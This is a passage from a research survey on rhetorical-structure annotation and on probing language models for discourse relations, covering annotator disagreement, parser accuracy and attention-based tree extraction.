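Some disagreements depend more on the annotator than on the text. Ignatev and colleagues compared pairs of experts on 74 Dutch texts and on 42 argumentative essays by learners of German. In the essays, one expert chose Conjunction and the other List 28 times, and in 26 of those cases the same expert chose Conjunction. In the Dutch texts, the experts split between Joint and Conjunction 23 times, and in 22 of those cases the same expert chose Joint. Across all the Dutch texts, one expert used Joint 57 times and the other 27.

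Experts also tended to fall back on Elaboration when they could not settle on a more precise label. Ignatev and colleagues doubt that Elaboration is worth keeping as an alternative reading alongside a more specific label, because a span that gives evidence for a claim usually also elaborates on it.

Habits like these can raise a probe's score for the wrong reason. A probe trained on one annotator's trees could learn her preference for List and do well on her other trees, even if the model's state contains nothing about the argument except that several similar items are coming. Testing the probe on another annotator's trees would reveal the problem, but RST-DT does not identify who drew which tree. Its main version also came from a reconciliation that used the parallel versions, so the two are not independent. GUM, the most varied of the corpora, has no parallel annotation because its development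 procedure deliberately avoids comparing annotators this way. Nobody can therefore measure from GUM alone how often a second annotator would have agreed with its trees.

### What disagreement does to a probe's score

A simple model gives an idea of how well a perfect probe could score. Suppose that each relation has one correct label out of *K*, and that each annotator finds it with probability *a*, independently of the other. An annotator who misses it picks one of the *K* − 1 wrong labels, each with equal probability. Two annotators then agree either because both are right, with probability *a*², or because both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)², and happen to pick the same wrong label, which they do once in *K* − 1 times:

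$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{K-1}$$

A probe that always output the correct label would match one annotator's labels at the rate *a*, so *a* is the ceiling on a probe's score.

In Hewett and Stede's *Wall Street Journal* texts, the annotators linked the same units in 562 cases. They agreed on both relation and nuclearity in 397 of these, or 71 per cent, and differed on at least one in the other 165. Solving the equation gives an *a* of about .84, whether *K* is 18 or 78. The same calculation gives about .77 for the UN speeches and .76 for the German texts. Under these assumptions, a second annotator would match 71 per cent of the *Wall Street Journal* labels and a perfect probe would match 84 per cent, so a probe that scored 75 per cent would match the labels more often than a trained person does.

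One can also use a probe's score to estimate how often it is right. If the probe is right with probability *p* and its errors are unrelated to the annotator's, its expected score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1). With *K* = 18 labels and *a* = .84, a score of 60 per cent implies that the probe is right about 71 per cent of the time.

These figures are only illustrations, because every assumption behind them is doubtful. For example, errors are not spread evenly over the labels. If every mistaken annotator chose the same wrong label, *a* would fall slightly, to .82. Shared habits have a larger effect. If both annotators chose Elaboration in 10 per cent of cases when a more specific label was correct, *a* would fall to about .74. That ceiling applies only to a probe that gives correct answers. A probe trained on these labels could exceed it by learning to output Elaboration in the same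 places.

If the roughly 90 vague cases, where several readings are valid, count as agreement, the rate rises to 87 per cent and *a* to about .93, so the annotators look much more reliable. But a probe scored against a single tree still loses a point whenever it gives a valid reading that the annotator did not choose.

The *Wall Street Journal* figure may be too high for another reason. If the main version of RST-DT is one of the two trees in each pair, the annotators had already reconciled some of their differences. This might partly explain why the share of perfect matches is 49 per cent in the *Journal* articles and below 30 per cent in the other collections. The calculation also covers only cases in which both annotators linked the same units. They often did not do so for relations between two halves of an article, so the ceiling for those relations is probably lower, but no one has enough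 doubly annotated articles to estimate it well.

### Possible remedies

Merging similar labels removes some of the noise. Of the 165 *Wall Street Journal* cases, 31 differed only in the suffix for embedded units or in which of two subtypes of Elaboration the annotators had chosen. Counting those as agreement raises the ceiling from .84 to about .87. Kappa also rose modestly, by .04 or .05 in the 1999 study when about 70 relations were merged into 18 classes, and by .02 to .05 for the pairs in RST-DT with 16 classes. Marcu and colleagues thought that deciding where to attach a unit might be harder than choosing its relation, and merging labels does not help with that. Merging also loses distinctions, as already seen with the broad Explanation class, which no longer separates an argument from a causal story.

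A second possibility is to collect many judgements and use their distribution as the target. If six annotators out of ten chose Evidence in the bridge text and four chose Motivation, a good probe would give Evidence a probability of about .6 and Motivation about .4. Probes already output probabilities, so the method need not change. It needs many annotators, however, and Hoek and Scholman discuss using crowds of untrained people because experts are slow and expensive. Untrained people cannot easily learn a full RST manual, so researchers simplify the task, for instance by asking which connective fits between two passages. This produces labels for local relations but no tree. The distribution also reflects carelessness as well as real ambiguity, although statistical models can give less weight to unreliable annotators.

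The third option, which Das and colleagues favour, is to treat competing expert trees as part of the correct answer. They used a file format called URML, which stores alternative analyses of the same passage and lets them share the parts on which the annotators agree. URML could represent all the differences between their two experts on seven texts. The secondary relations that Zeldes and colleagues allow in eRST would capture fewer differences, because they require an overt signal, and roughly half of the 28 German cases in which both relations belonged in the analysis had no clear signal.

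Keeping both trees requires annotating each document twice, and a single RST-DT document took between half an hour and several hours to annotate. Keeping both also makes the test easier because a probe can match either tree, so text-only baselines must be scored the same way.

Accepting either answer separately for each decision can reward a probe for mixing two incompatible analyses. In the hardware-store text, the main point and the grouping both depend on the speaker's plan. A probe that predicted the party-planner's grouping and the shelf-builder's main point would be marked correct on both, although the combination fits neither speaker. URML can record that one choice depends on another only by storing two complete analyses. An experimenter can avoid rewarding such mixtures by scoring the probe's whole prediction against each tree and keeping the better score.

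## Labelling text that a model wrote

The trees discussed so far describe texts that people wrote. When a model continues from "The city should close the old bridge", the continuation has no tree, so the experimenter has to hire annotators or run a parser to make one.

Annotators can analyse a machine-written text as they would any other, but they are slow. At an hour per document, which is within the range for RST-DT, a thousand article-length continuations would take a thousand hours, or two thousand if each continuation gets a second tree. A parser can label any number of texts with little effort, but it makes more mistakes, and some of them can raise a probe's score instead of lowering it.

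### What a parser does and how researchers score it

UniRST, which Chistova trained on 18 treebanks in 11 languages, works in four stages. A pretrained language model turns the tokens into vectors, a second component marks the EDU boundaries, and a third builds the tree from the top down by repeatedly splitting a span in two. A classifier then gives each join its nuclearity and relation. Since the treebanks use different labels, the classifier covers all the labels and blocks those absent from the treebank whose scheme it is applying. On the bridge text, the parser should find four units, split the text after unit 1, split the remainder after unit 3, then separate units 2 and 3. Other parsers work from the bottom up, joining neighbouring spans until only one is left.

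Researchers score each stage against a human tree. They score segmentation with F1, which penalises both missed and spurious boundaries. They score the tree by comparing its joins with those in the human tree. A binary tree over *n* EDUs has *n* − 1 joins. A join counts towards the Span score if a join in the human tree covers the same text. The Nuclearity score also requires the nuclearity label to match, the Relation score also requires the relation label to match, and the Full score requires both labels to match.

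Suppose a parser produces the alternative bridge tree from the kappa example, with the tunnel (unit 4) attached directly to span 1–3. Two of its three joins, those covering 2–3 and 1–4, also occur in the Potsdam-style tree with the same labels, so all four scores are 67 per cent.

Some researchers use a more lenient measure called RST-Parseval, which scores the pieces being joined. Many of these are single EDUs, which a parser cannot get wrong if it receives the correct segmentation. In that case, a Span score of *S* on the strict measure becomes

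$$S_{\text{lenient}} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

and the 67 per cent above becomes 83. This makes some published scores hard to compare. Sediqin and Argamon (2026), in *RAG-RST*, had the language model Llama 3 label each join after seeing 50 similar examples from GUM. They report a Span score of 89.2 and a Full score of 67.4 on RST-DT, apparently well ahead of every other parser. But they name RST-Parseval as their measure, and 89.2 on that measure corresponds to roughly 78 on the strict one, which other current parsers also reach when given the correct units.

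### Accuracy beside human agreement

In *Worth Their Weights?*, the most recent broad comparison, Gessler and Zeldes (2026) trained parsers based on several kinds of language model and also prompted very large models to parse without any training. The table gives some of their results and Chistova's, as percentages on the strict measure, for parsers that started from text without EDU boundaries.

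| Parser | Test texts | Relation labels | Units | Span | Nuclearity | Relation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chistova, UniRST | RST-DT | 18 | 97.8 | 75.6 | 65.1 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| | GUM | 15 | 95.2 | 66.7 | 54.7 | 48.0 | 46.9 |
| | Potsdam commentaries | 25 | 96.5 | 66.3 | 45.5 | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| | UN speeches | 28 | 88.8 | 52.0 | 40.1 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Gessler and Zeldes, trained, 31 billion parameters | RST-DT | 18 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
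| Gessler and Zeldes, trained, 400 million parameters | GUM | 32 | 94.7 | 72.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Gessler and Zeldes, prompted, 1.6 trillion parameters | RST-DT | 18 | 66.3 | 46.3 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 28.2 |

Finding the units is nearly solved for news, but even there the best parser gets little more than half of the joins completely right. Scores are lowest for the commentaries and speeches, which are the best collections for studying arguments. Those collections are also small and have more labels, so argument may not be the only reason for the low scores.

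Shahmohammadi and Stede also ran a parser on their German commentaries and scored it in the same way as their annotators. The parser, a 2014 design that was given the correct units, scored 77 for spans, 55 for nuclearity and 35 for relations, compared with 85, 65 and 44 for the annotators. Its score for relations was about four fifths of human agreement. But one annotator drew all the trees used to train and test the parser, so part of its score may come from learning her habits.

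RST-DT allows a rougher comparison. Given the correct units, one of Gessler and Zeldes's parsers found 78.3 per cent of spans and got 57.3 per cent of joins completely right. It therefore chose both labels correctly for about 73 per cent of the spans it found, close to the 71 per cent agreement between Hewett and Stede's annotators on units they both linked. The annotators' task was harder because they had far more labels to choose from, but the parser seems to label the spans it finds about as consistently as a second person would.

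Results for prompted models conflict. Even with five worked examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model in the table, failed to produce a well-formed tree for 9 of the 38 test articles. *Disco-RAG* (2026) reports much higher scores (70.4 for spans, 63.1 for nuclearity and 58.6 for relations) for Llama 3.3, a smaller model with 70 billion parameters and no training in parsing. Its relation score equals the best that Gessler and Zeldes obtained from any trained parser. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain the gap, but until someone confirms the cause, anyone who prompts a model for labels should measure the accuracy of their exact set-up.

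### Where parsers fail

Parsers are less reliable on larger spans. Given the correct units, one of Gessler and Zeldes's best parsers found 94 per cent of the two-unit spans in RST-DT, 59 per cent of those with 9 to 16 units, and 33 per cent of those with more than 32. On GUM, their best parsers got the span and both labels right for only 16 to 19 per cent of joins covering 17 to 32 units. Automatic labels are therefore nearly useless for testing whether a model has an outline of a whole article.

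In *What's Hard in English RST Parsing?*, Liu, Aoyama and Zeldes (2023) looked for the causes of such errors. They trained a top-down and a bottom-up parser five times each and recorded which units most runs attached or labelled wrongly. Relations between sentences were the main difficulty. Connectives helped, but mattered less than whether a relation stayed inside one sentence. The two parsers made much the same mistakes.

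Some relations are also harder to label than others. In the GUM texts that Liu and colleagues examined, 92 per cent of relations in the Contingency class have a connective, usually "if", compared with only 12.5 per cent in the Explanation class and under 2 per cent in the Evaluation class. Parsers tend to choose the most common labels too often, especially Elaboration. Shahmohammadi and Stede's parser often confused causal relations, which they took to include Evidence, Reason and Motivation, with elaboration or commentary. Such a parser could miss the relations that distinguish an argument from a description.

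Some mismatches with the treebank are not mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined connectives that did not correspond to any relation in the human tree. In one story, a character asks "if Steven didn't see it as weird, why should it bother us?" The treebank labels the first clause as an Explanation, but parsers chose Contingency, presumably because of the "if". Both readings are reasonable. Twelve of these connectives occurred in RST-DT test articles that a second annotator had also analysed, and for nine of them, that annotator had chosen the relation the connective suggested. The sample is small, but the result fits Hewett and Stede's finding that in many disagreements between people, neither side is wrong.

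Parsers also score lower on new genres. Chistova tested UniRST on the eight genres that GUM now reserves for testing, none of which was in the parser's training data. The Full score fell to 39.4, from 46.9 on GUM's usual genres. A parser trained on GUM alone scored 38.6 on the new genres, so training on the other 17 treebanks hardly helped.

### Parsing machine-written text

Text from a language model is another unfamiliar genre for a parser, and all the accuracy figures above are for human writing. Those figures may be too high even for human writing, because GUM's trees are public and copies of RST-DT's circulate online. Gessler and Zeldes did not check whether the language models behind their parsers had seen the test trees in training. A parser has no such advantage on newly generated text, whose trees cannot have been in the training data.

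Researchers have nevertheless used parsers to compare human and machine writing, as *Under the Surface* (2024) did with pairs of texts. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) parsed human and machine-written news, essays, stories and scientific text. Attribution and temporal relations were unusually common in the human texts, and Elaboration and Cause were unusually common in the machine-written ones. Machine writing may well elaborate more, but a parser that defaults to Elaboration on unfamiliar text would produce the same pattern.

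Li and colleagues used the parses to detect machine-written and machine-edited text. When they switched parsers, the detection rate barely changed, from 83.1 to 82.9 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This shows that their detector does not depend on the quirks of one parser. The trees could still be wrong, since one parser is an extension of the other and both could make the same mistakes.

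In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) give an example of a more careful check, using a different annotation scheme. They divided introductions to linguistics papers into steps such as reviewing earlier research or pointing out a gap. They had ChatGPT label the steps in 32 human-written introductions and compared its labels with an expert's. ChatGPT was correct 69 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for two trained students. The researchers then used ChatGPT to label 608 introductions written by four models, including ChatGPT itself.

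The generated introductions followed the textbook order more closely than the human ones. Sadallah and colleagues argue that using the same annotator, ChatGPT, for both kinds of text rules out the annotator as the cause. That holds only if ChatGPT labels both kinds equally well, and they had tested it only on human writing. They also cite a finding that language models lean towards the textbook order when they analyse such texts, so ChatGPT's labels could exaggerate the difference. But some of the difference is probably real, because a student who had read a summary of these tendencies correctly identified the source of 108 out of 120 introductions, nearly always citing their structure.

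### When the probe and the parser share their mistakes

Nearly all current parsers are built on language models. *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing* (2024) describes parsers made by fine-tuning large language models, and Gessler and Zeldes used the kinds of Gemma and Qwen models that researchers might also want to probe. If a probe on Qwen's hidden states predicts the labels that a Qwen-based parser assigns, the result may show only that two versions of Qwen respond to the same features of a text.

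Suppose the parser and the probe are each right about 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about half of the relations (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, plus a few cases where both make the same mistake by chance). If the probe makes exactly the same mistakes as the parser, they will agree on every relation, even though the probe is still right only 70 per cent of the time. The ceiling calculated earlier for human labels does not apply here because it assumed unrelated mistakes.

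The problem is most obvious in tests of recognition, where the model under study and the parser have processed the same spans. In a test of anticipation, the parser also processes text that did not exist when the model computed the state, so a probe that beats the baselines must be detecting something about what is coming. That may be only the next word, as with "Because" in the bridge text. One GUM passage labelled as an Evaluation begins "But even this presents a problem", and parsers labelled it a contrast, probably because of the "But". A probe that detected only the coming "But" could predict this incorrect label.

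### Checks on automatic labels

The most useful check is to have people annotate some of the model's own continuations, without seeing the parser's trees, and to keep these texts out of the probe's training data. With 200 relations and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 6 points, or somewhat more because relations in one text are not independent. If the probe usually matches the parser on relations where the parser and the annotators differ, it has probably learned the parser's biases. *Disco-RAG* describes a check that takes less work, in which people rated sampled trees and average acceptability was 72 per cent. But someone who finds a finished tree acceptable might have drawn a different one, so such ratings probably overstate accuracy.

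Using several parsers helps if they are likely to make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that changing the order in which a parser builds the tree is not enough to make its mistakes differ. It would be better to add a parser with no language model inside, such as the one Shahmohammadi and Stede used, which relies on parts of speech, grammatical links, word clusters and the position of each unit. It is less accurate, but if a probe predicted its labels too, the probe would be less likely to be exploiting quirks of language models. Parsers often learn from the same treebanks, so they could still share the annotators' habits.

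An experimenter can also keep only the labels that parsers usually get right. Liu and colleagues tried to predict which units their parsers would get wrong without using a human tree. Their predictions were right 65 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for always guessing "no error", so filtering labels this way would remove only some of the bad ones. The remaining labels would mostly be for relations inside a sentence or with an obvious connective, which provide the least evidence about planning. For implicit relations between sentences, parser labels could still serve as training data if people label the test set. For joins between large parts of a text, where even the best parsers are usually wrong, people would have to label the training data too.

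## Probes of structure in text the model has already read

Researchers have trained probes on discourse labels since at least 2019. They have tried to decode the relation between two spans, which span is more central, the order of sentences, and the shape of whole trees. Almost all of these probes test recognition, because the model has already read all the text the label describes.

The results are still relevant to planning, because a model that could not represent an Evidence relation between two sentences it had just read would be unlikely to represent one in advance. The studies also show which shallow cues let a probe score well without any information about the argument, and a probe for upcoming structure could rely on many of the same cues.

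Most of the models in the early studies were encoders, which process a whole text at once, so their states for each word can depend on the words before and after it. The best known is Google's BERT, released in 2018. When BERT processes the bridge text, its states for "The city should close the old bridge" already depend on the later mentions of the cracked supports, the inspection and the tunnel, so a probe on those states cannot show whether the model anticipates them. Today's chatbots use decoders, whose states depend only on earlier text.

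### Early tests and their shallow cues

*Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations* (Chen, Chu and Gimpel, 2019) introduced DiscoEval, a suite of seven groups of tasks. A model turns each sentence or EDU into a single vector, and a simple classifier receives the vectors. For relations, the classifier receives one vector for each of the two spans.

Where a connective such as "But" linked two PDTB sentences, Chen and colleagues deleted it before the model read them, because it is the most obvious cue to the relation. BERT-Large, the bigger of two BERT models, then scored 44.3 per cent on 12 classes of relation, and 43.6 per cent on 11 classes where the original text had no connective. On RST-DT, where the connectives stayed in, it scored 59.1 per cent on 18 classes. A high score is easier to reach there because Elaboration alone makes up 37 per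 cent of the labels.

A sentence's position can be partly predicted from that sentence alone. Chen and colleagues took five consecutive sentences, moved one to the front and used the classifier to predict where it belonged. With their own encoder, the classifier scored 47.3 per cent when given all five sentences and 43.2 per cent when given only the moved one, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The moved sentence alone therefore accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement over guessing. An opening sentence often introduces someone by name, for instance, and later ones use a pronoun.

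They also gave 50 examples from each source to a native English speaker. On the position task, this person got 94 per cent right for short stories, against 63.4 per cent for BERT-Large. But the person got only 64 per cent right when deciding which of two neighbouring Wikipedia sentences came first, against 70.4 per cent for BERT-Large. Fifty examples leave a wide margin of error, but a classifier that beats a reader at ordering sentences may well be using something other than the discourse.

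Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, probed for properties of whole documents. They ran an RST parser on film reviews, kept 40,833 of them and reduced each tree to 24 numbers. Eighteen count how often each relation occurs, four describe the depth and branching of the tree, and two give the mean and variance of EDU length. The probe had to predict these numbers from the states of one of six models, each with 12 layers. The models were BERT, a multilingual BERT, the similar models RoBERTa, XLM and XLNet, and GPT-2, an early decoder from OpenAI.

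A review has as many states as it has tokens, so the probe first has to condense them. It reduces each state to ten numbers, multiplies these with one another in every combination, and sums the products over all the tokens:

$$A = (XW_d)^\top (XW_d)$$

Here *X* has one row per token, and *W<sub>d</sub>* is a table of learned weights. The result is a table of 100 numbers, whatever the review's length, which a linear map turns into the 24 predictions. Zhu and colleagues measured the average squared error. They scaled every feature to have a variance of 1, so a probe that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

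Length is an obvious shallow cue here. A longer review usually has more relations of every kind and a deeper tree, and the sums in *A* tend to grow with the number of tokens. Fortunately, the baselines had access to the same cue. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model's states with a fixed random vector for each word, the error was .724. With FastText, which gives each word a meaningful vector but ignores context, it was .699. So length and vocabulary together explain more than a quarter of the variance without any language model. (The paper also lists an error of 6,799 for guessing the tree features, but that figure matches the variance of the features before scaling and can't be compared with the others.)

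BERT and closely related models beat these baselines in almost every layer. GPT-2 did worst, and the average of its layers had a higher error than the random vectors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a decoder does worse because it has no access to later text. But they point out that no model can have a negative amount of rhetorical knowledge, so a result below the random baseline only shows that this probe failed to detect any.

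Even the successes are weak evidence about structure. The labels came from a parser that was trained on news and made visible mistakes on informal reviews. The 24 totals also do not show where in a review any relation occurs. A probe could predict many Attributions for a review because the review keeps using the word "said", even if the model has not linked any particular pair of spans.

### What guessing would score

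Koto and colleagues tested seven models on seven tasks in English. They froze each model and trained a small network on the states from one layer at a time. In most tasks, the network received vectors for two spans of text, or for a context and a candidate. For Chinese, German and Spanish, they tested only versions of BERT and left out tasks for which they had no data.

The table gives the English results for each model's best layer. The figures for guessing assume that the probe always chooses the most common label or picks a candidate at random. Some come from the label counts in the paper's appendix.

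| Task | Guessing | GPT-2 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next sentence from four | .25 | .93 | .99 (BERT, ALBERT) |
| Put 3–7 shuffled sentences in order (rank correlation) | 0 | .34 | .43 (ELECTRA) |
| Supply the missing connective, 15 choices | .2 | .52 | .59 (BERT) |
| Nuclearity of two spans, 3 choices | .59 | .77 | .81 (BERT) |
| Relation between two spans, 18 choices | .37 | .60 | .65 (BERT) |
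| Find the EDU boundaries (F1) | not given | .42 | .92 (RoBERTa) |
| Choose the ending of a story from two | .50 | .77 | .89 (ELECTRA) |

GPT-2, the only pure decoder, was among the weaker models. Koto and colleagues concluded that training a model only to predict the next word is less effective for capturing discourse. That was a reasonable conclusion in 2021 from models of about 110 million parameters, but most decoders in later studies are tens or hundreds of times larger.

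The scores for separate layers give some idea of how much shallow cues contribute. After the first of its 12 layers, GPT-2 already reached .55 on relations, .72 on nuclearity and .73 on story endings, which is between 70 and 85 per cent of its best layer's gain over guessing. By then each token has been through only one attention step, so the states still mostly reflect individual words. Individual words are informative in RST-DT. Attribution and Same-unit, two labels that can largely be identified from grammar, make up 21 per cent of the relations, and spans in the RST tasks can still contain their connectives. Koto and colleagues did not compare the probes with a predictor given only such cues or only span lengths.

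Comparisons between languages also depend on the guessing rate. BERT scored .68 on relations in Chinese and .35 in German. But the Chinese treebank has only four labels, and the most common covers 57 per cent of cases. The German treebank (the Potsdam commentaries) has 31, and the most common covers 11 per cent. The gain over guessing was therefore about twice as large in German.

Ordering sentences was the hardest task. Even the best models reached a correlation of only about .4 with the true order, and they did worse as the number of sentences increased. Koto and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were poor at modelling discourse over several sentences.

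Newer models do much better, at least when researchers ask them for the order directly. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) gave several models shuffled texts and asked for the right order. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, ordered 76 per cent of five-sentence stories perfectly, and DeepSeek-R1 77 per cent. Random ordering would succeed once in 120 attempts. GPT-5-mini also got 55 per cent of one set of research abstracts entirely right. The datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of these texts in training. A model that reasons in writing can also try out several orders before it answers, so its success does not show that the order was present in a single hidden state. Still, the low correlations of 2021 are weak evidence about current models.

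### Extracting trees from attention

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training and not from what the model represents. Another method needs no training because it derives a tree directly from the model's attention weights. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For every token, a head computes weights that determine how much information the token takes from each of the others. If a head gives a high weight to the link between two EDUs, they may belong close together in the tree.

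*Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers* (2021) built trees this way from models that summarise text. Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, adapted the method to BERT and to the encoder half of BART, a model that combines an encoder with a decoder. Many articles are too long for these models to read in one go, so the method has four steps:

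1. Slide a window over the article one token at a time, run the model on each window, and save the attention weights of one head.
2. For each pair of tokens, average the weights over all the windows that contain both.
3. For each pair of EDUs, average the weights between their tokens in both directions. An article with *n* EDUs now has an *n* × *n* table of scores.
4. Search for the tree that fits the table best.

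For the last step, Huber and Carenini used two standard algorithms. CKY finds the best tree of nested spans, like the trees discussed so far. The Eisner algorithm finds the best dependency tree, which links each unit directly to another unit and has no larger spans.

If a head strongly links the cracked supports (unit 2) to the inspection (unit 3) in the bridge text, the first algorithm will tend to correctly join these two first. But if the head also links the inspection to the tunnel (unit 4), only because they are neighbours, the second algorithm may attach the tunnel to the inspection instead of to the argument for closing the bridge. The result is a chain in which every unit depends on the one before it. Of the chain's three links, only the tunnel's is wrong.

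Huber and Carenini scored the trees on 38 test articles from RST-DT and 20 documents from GUM. The table shows the percentage of spans that match the human tree on the strict measure, and the percentage of units linked to the correct unit. The simple baseline for spans is a tree that always branches to the right, and for links it is a chain.

| | RST-DT spans | RST-DT links | GUM spans | GUM links |
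|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 9.3 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Untrained BERT, best head | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT, best head | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| BART, best head | 39.1 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |
| Parser trained on the treebank | 72.0 | 71.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |

BERT and BART easily beat the branching tree on spans, but so does a version of BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about discourse. Against this untrained model, which is the fairer comparison, BERT's advantage on RST-DT is about 10 points and BART's is about 14. These figures come from the best of BERT's 144 heads and BART's 192, chosen by their scores on the same test documents. BERT's median head found 27.0 per cent of the spans in RST-DT, compared with 23.4 per cent for the median untrained head.

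The best heads partly match the trees, and not only in the easiest cases. The trained parsers had missed more than 20 per cent of the spans that the method found correctly. Huber and Carenini also fine-tuned the models on other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, and the same small group of heads continued to give the best trees. But a head that mostly links words within a sentence would also find many correct spans, because annotators usually complete each sentence before joining it to others. The comparison does not include a baseline that builds a tree for each sentence and then joins the sentences arbitrarily, which would have tested this explanation.

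Position accounts for nearly all of the models' performance on links. BERT scores only 3.5 to 5 points higher than the chain, and BART matches the chain on GUM. Huber and Carenini found that the extracted dependency trees resembled the chain more than any of the other trees they compared them with.

*Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (2023) applied a similar method to conversation, adding the rule that no utterance may depend on a later one, since the speaker could not have known what would follow. Trees extracted this way cannot reveal a plan, however accurate they are, because a model has no attention weights between two spans until it has processed both.

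### Relations in larger decoders

Eichin and colleagues combined the two approaches by training probes on attention weights. They tested 23 decoders with up to 72 billion parameters on 13 languages, using the 17 classes described earlier. Their probe receives three numbers from each head. The first is the highest weight between any token of the earlier span and any token of the later one, and the other two are the highest weights within each span. If *X<sub>ℓh</sub>*(*k*, *l*) is the weight between tokens *k* and *l* for head *h* in layer *ℓ*, and *I*<sub>1</sub> and *I*<sub>2</sub> are the tokens of the two spans, then

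$$C_{\ell h} = \max_{k \in I_1,\; l \in I_2} X_{\ell h}(k,l), \qquad D_{m,\ell h} = \max_{k,\,l \in I_m} X_{\ell h}(k,l)$$

where *m* is 1 for the earlier span and 2 for the later one. Suppose the two spans are "The city should close the old bridge" and "Its supports are cracked". For a head that connects pronouns with what they refer to, *C* would probably be the weight that links "Its" to "bridge". Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, has 1,024 heads, so each pair of spans becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. A small neural network then assigns the list to one of the 17 classes.

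Eichin and colleagues compared their probes with DisCoDisCo, a fine-tuned classifier. A single DisCoDisCo trained on all the languages at once was right 47.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the datasets, while separate ones trained for each dataset averaged 65.7 per cent. The probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 49.1 per cent. Probes on larger models generally did better, and the best, on the multilingual model Aya-23-35B, reached 58.2 per cent, which was still below the average for the separately trained classifiers.

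The probes transferred well between languages. On Aya-23-35B, a probe trained on all the data matched or beat probes trained on one language in most cases, with a gain of 6.9 points for Turkish. A probe trained only on English scored between 45 and 49 per cent on French, Portuguese and Spanish. It could have relied on an attention head that picks out connectives in several languages, but not on a list of English connectives, because attention weights do not identify words.

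The middle layers generalised best. Accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15, and in the upper layers it fell by almost half for Turkish and Thai. The probes did well on contrasts and purposes but consistently badly on Explanation, which they often confused with Elaboration. The Explanation class contains reasons and justifications, which arguments such as the one about the bridge depend on.

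For Phi-4, a model trained mainly on English, the full probe scored 51.9 per cent, compared with 46.9 using only the weights between the spans and 41.3 using only the weights inside each span. The last figure suggests that much of the score can come from properties of the separate spans rather than a link between them. A connective at the start of the second span would be one such property. Length could be another, because the highest of many weights tends to be larger than the highest of a few. DisCoDisCo provides a useful baseline for the overall score, but it can use the same cues, so the comparison does not show how much they contribute. The Thai data contain only relations with a connective, which Eichin and colleagues give as a likely reason why Thai behaved differently from the other languages.

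Li and Carenini instead tested whether models could name the relation. GPT-5-mini got 47 per cent right on both the RST and the PDTB datasets, while the best fine-tuned system, with at most 4 billion parameters, got 65 per cent on RST and 79 per cent on PDTB. These scores can't be compared with those of Eichin and colleagues, who used a different label set. A prompted model also has to infer how the annotators applied their labels, whereas a probe or a fine-tuned system is trained on thousands of labelled examples. A model that fails to name a relation may therefore still have the information.

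Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, tried more directly to control for the connective. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fill a gap with "able" or "unable". The answer is "able" for someone who studied hard, *so* was ___ to pass, and "unable" for someone who breaks rules, *so* was ___ to join the team. Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses both answers, and adding "not" to the first verb reverses them again. If all combinations are equally common, neither the connective nor the verb predicts the answer by itself. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama had an F1 score of .96 and Mistral .80.

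Bhattacharyya and Wein then trained a linear probe on each of Llama's heads to predict the answer. At the last token of the prompt, the probes on most heads above layer 11 were accurate, and several in layers 13 and 14 were nearly perfect. At the connective, the best probes were mostly in layers 8 to 16, but two in layer 3 were also nearly perfect.

A linear probe can't compute the answer from the connective and the verb if the head represents them separately, because the effect of each depends on the other. Success on a balanced set would therefore show that the model had already combined them. However, the two heads in layer 3 are so early in the model that they may simply register "so" or "yet", which would be enough if most of the probe's examples had positive verbs. Separate scores for each combination of connective and verb would show whether this is the case. The dataset is also small,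 with 130 generated samples for training the probes and 30 for testing. The same study also used activation patching to see which layers affect the answer.

### What comes closest to anticipation

In one of Koto and colleagues' tasks, the probe chooses the next sentence of an article from four candidates. In another, it chooses between two endings for a four-sentence story. The model reads every candidate before the probe chooses, so the probe only has to recognise which one fits. The tasks would test anticipation if the probe had to predict the continuation from the context alone.

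Recognising the next sentence can be very easy. One example in the paper is about a cruise ship that capsized near Jianli in China, with only 14 survivors. Three of the four candidates are about a broadcaster's satellites, opposition candidates and six men acquitted of a bombing. The fourth is about the continuing search for eight people still missing. Matching the topic is enough to find the answer, which probably explains why models that could barely put sentences in order scored above .9. BERT also had an advantage because its original training included a version of this task.

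Choosing between the story endings is harder, because both fit the topic. But Koto and colleagues had to use the first version of the test, because the answers to a later version with less biased endings were not public. The wording of the endings in the first version gives some clue to which is right, so a probe can beat guessing without using the story. Koto and colleagues did not report how well a probe would do from the endings alone.

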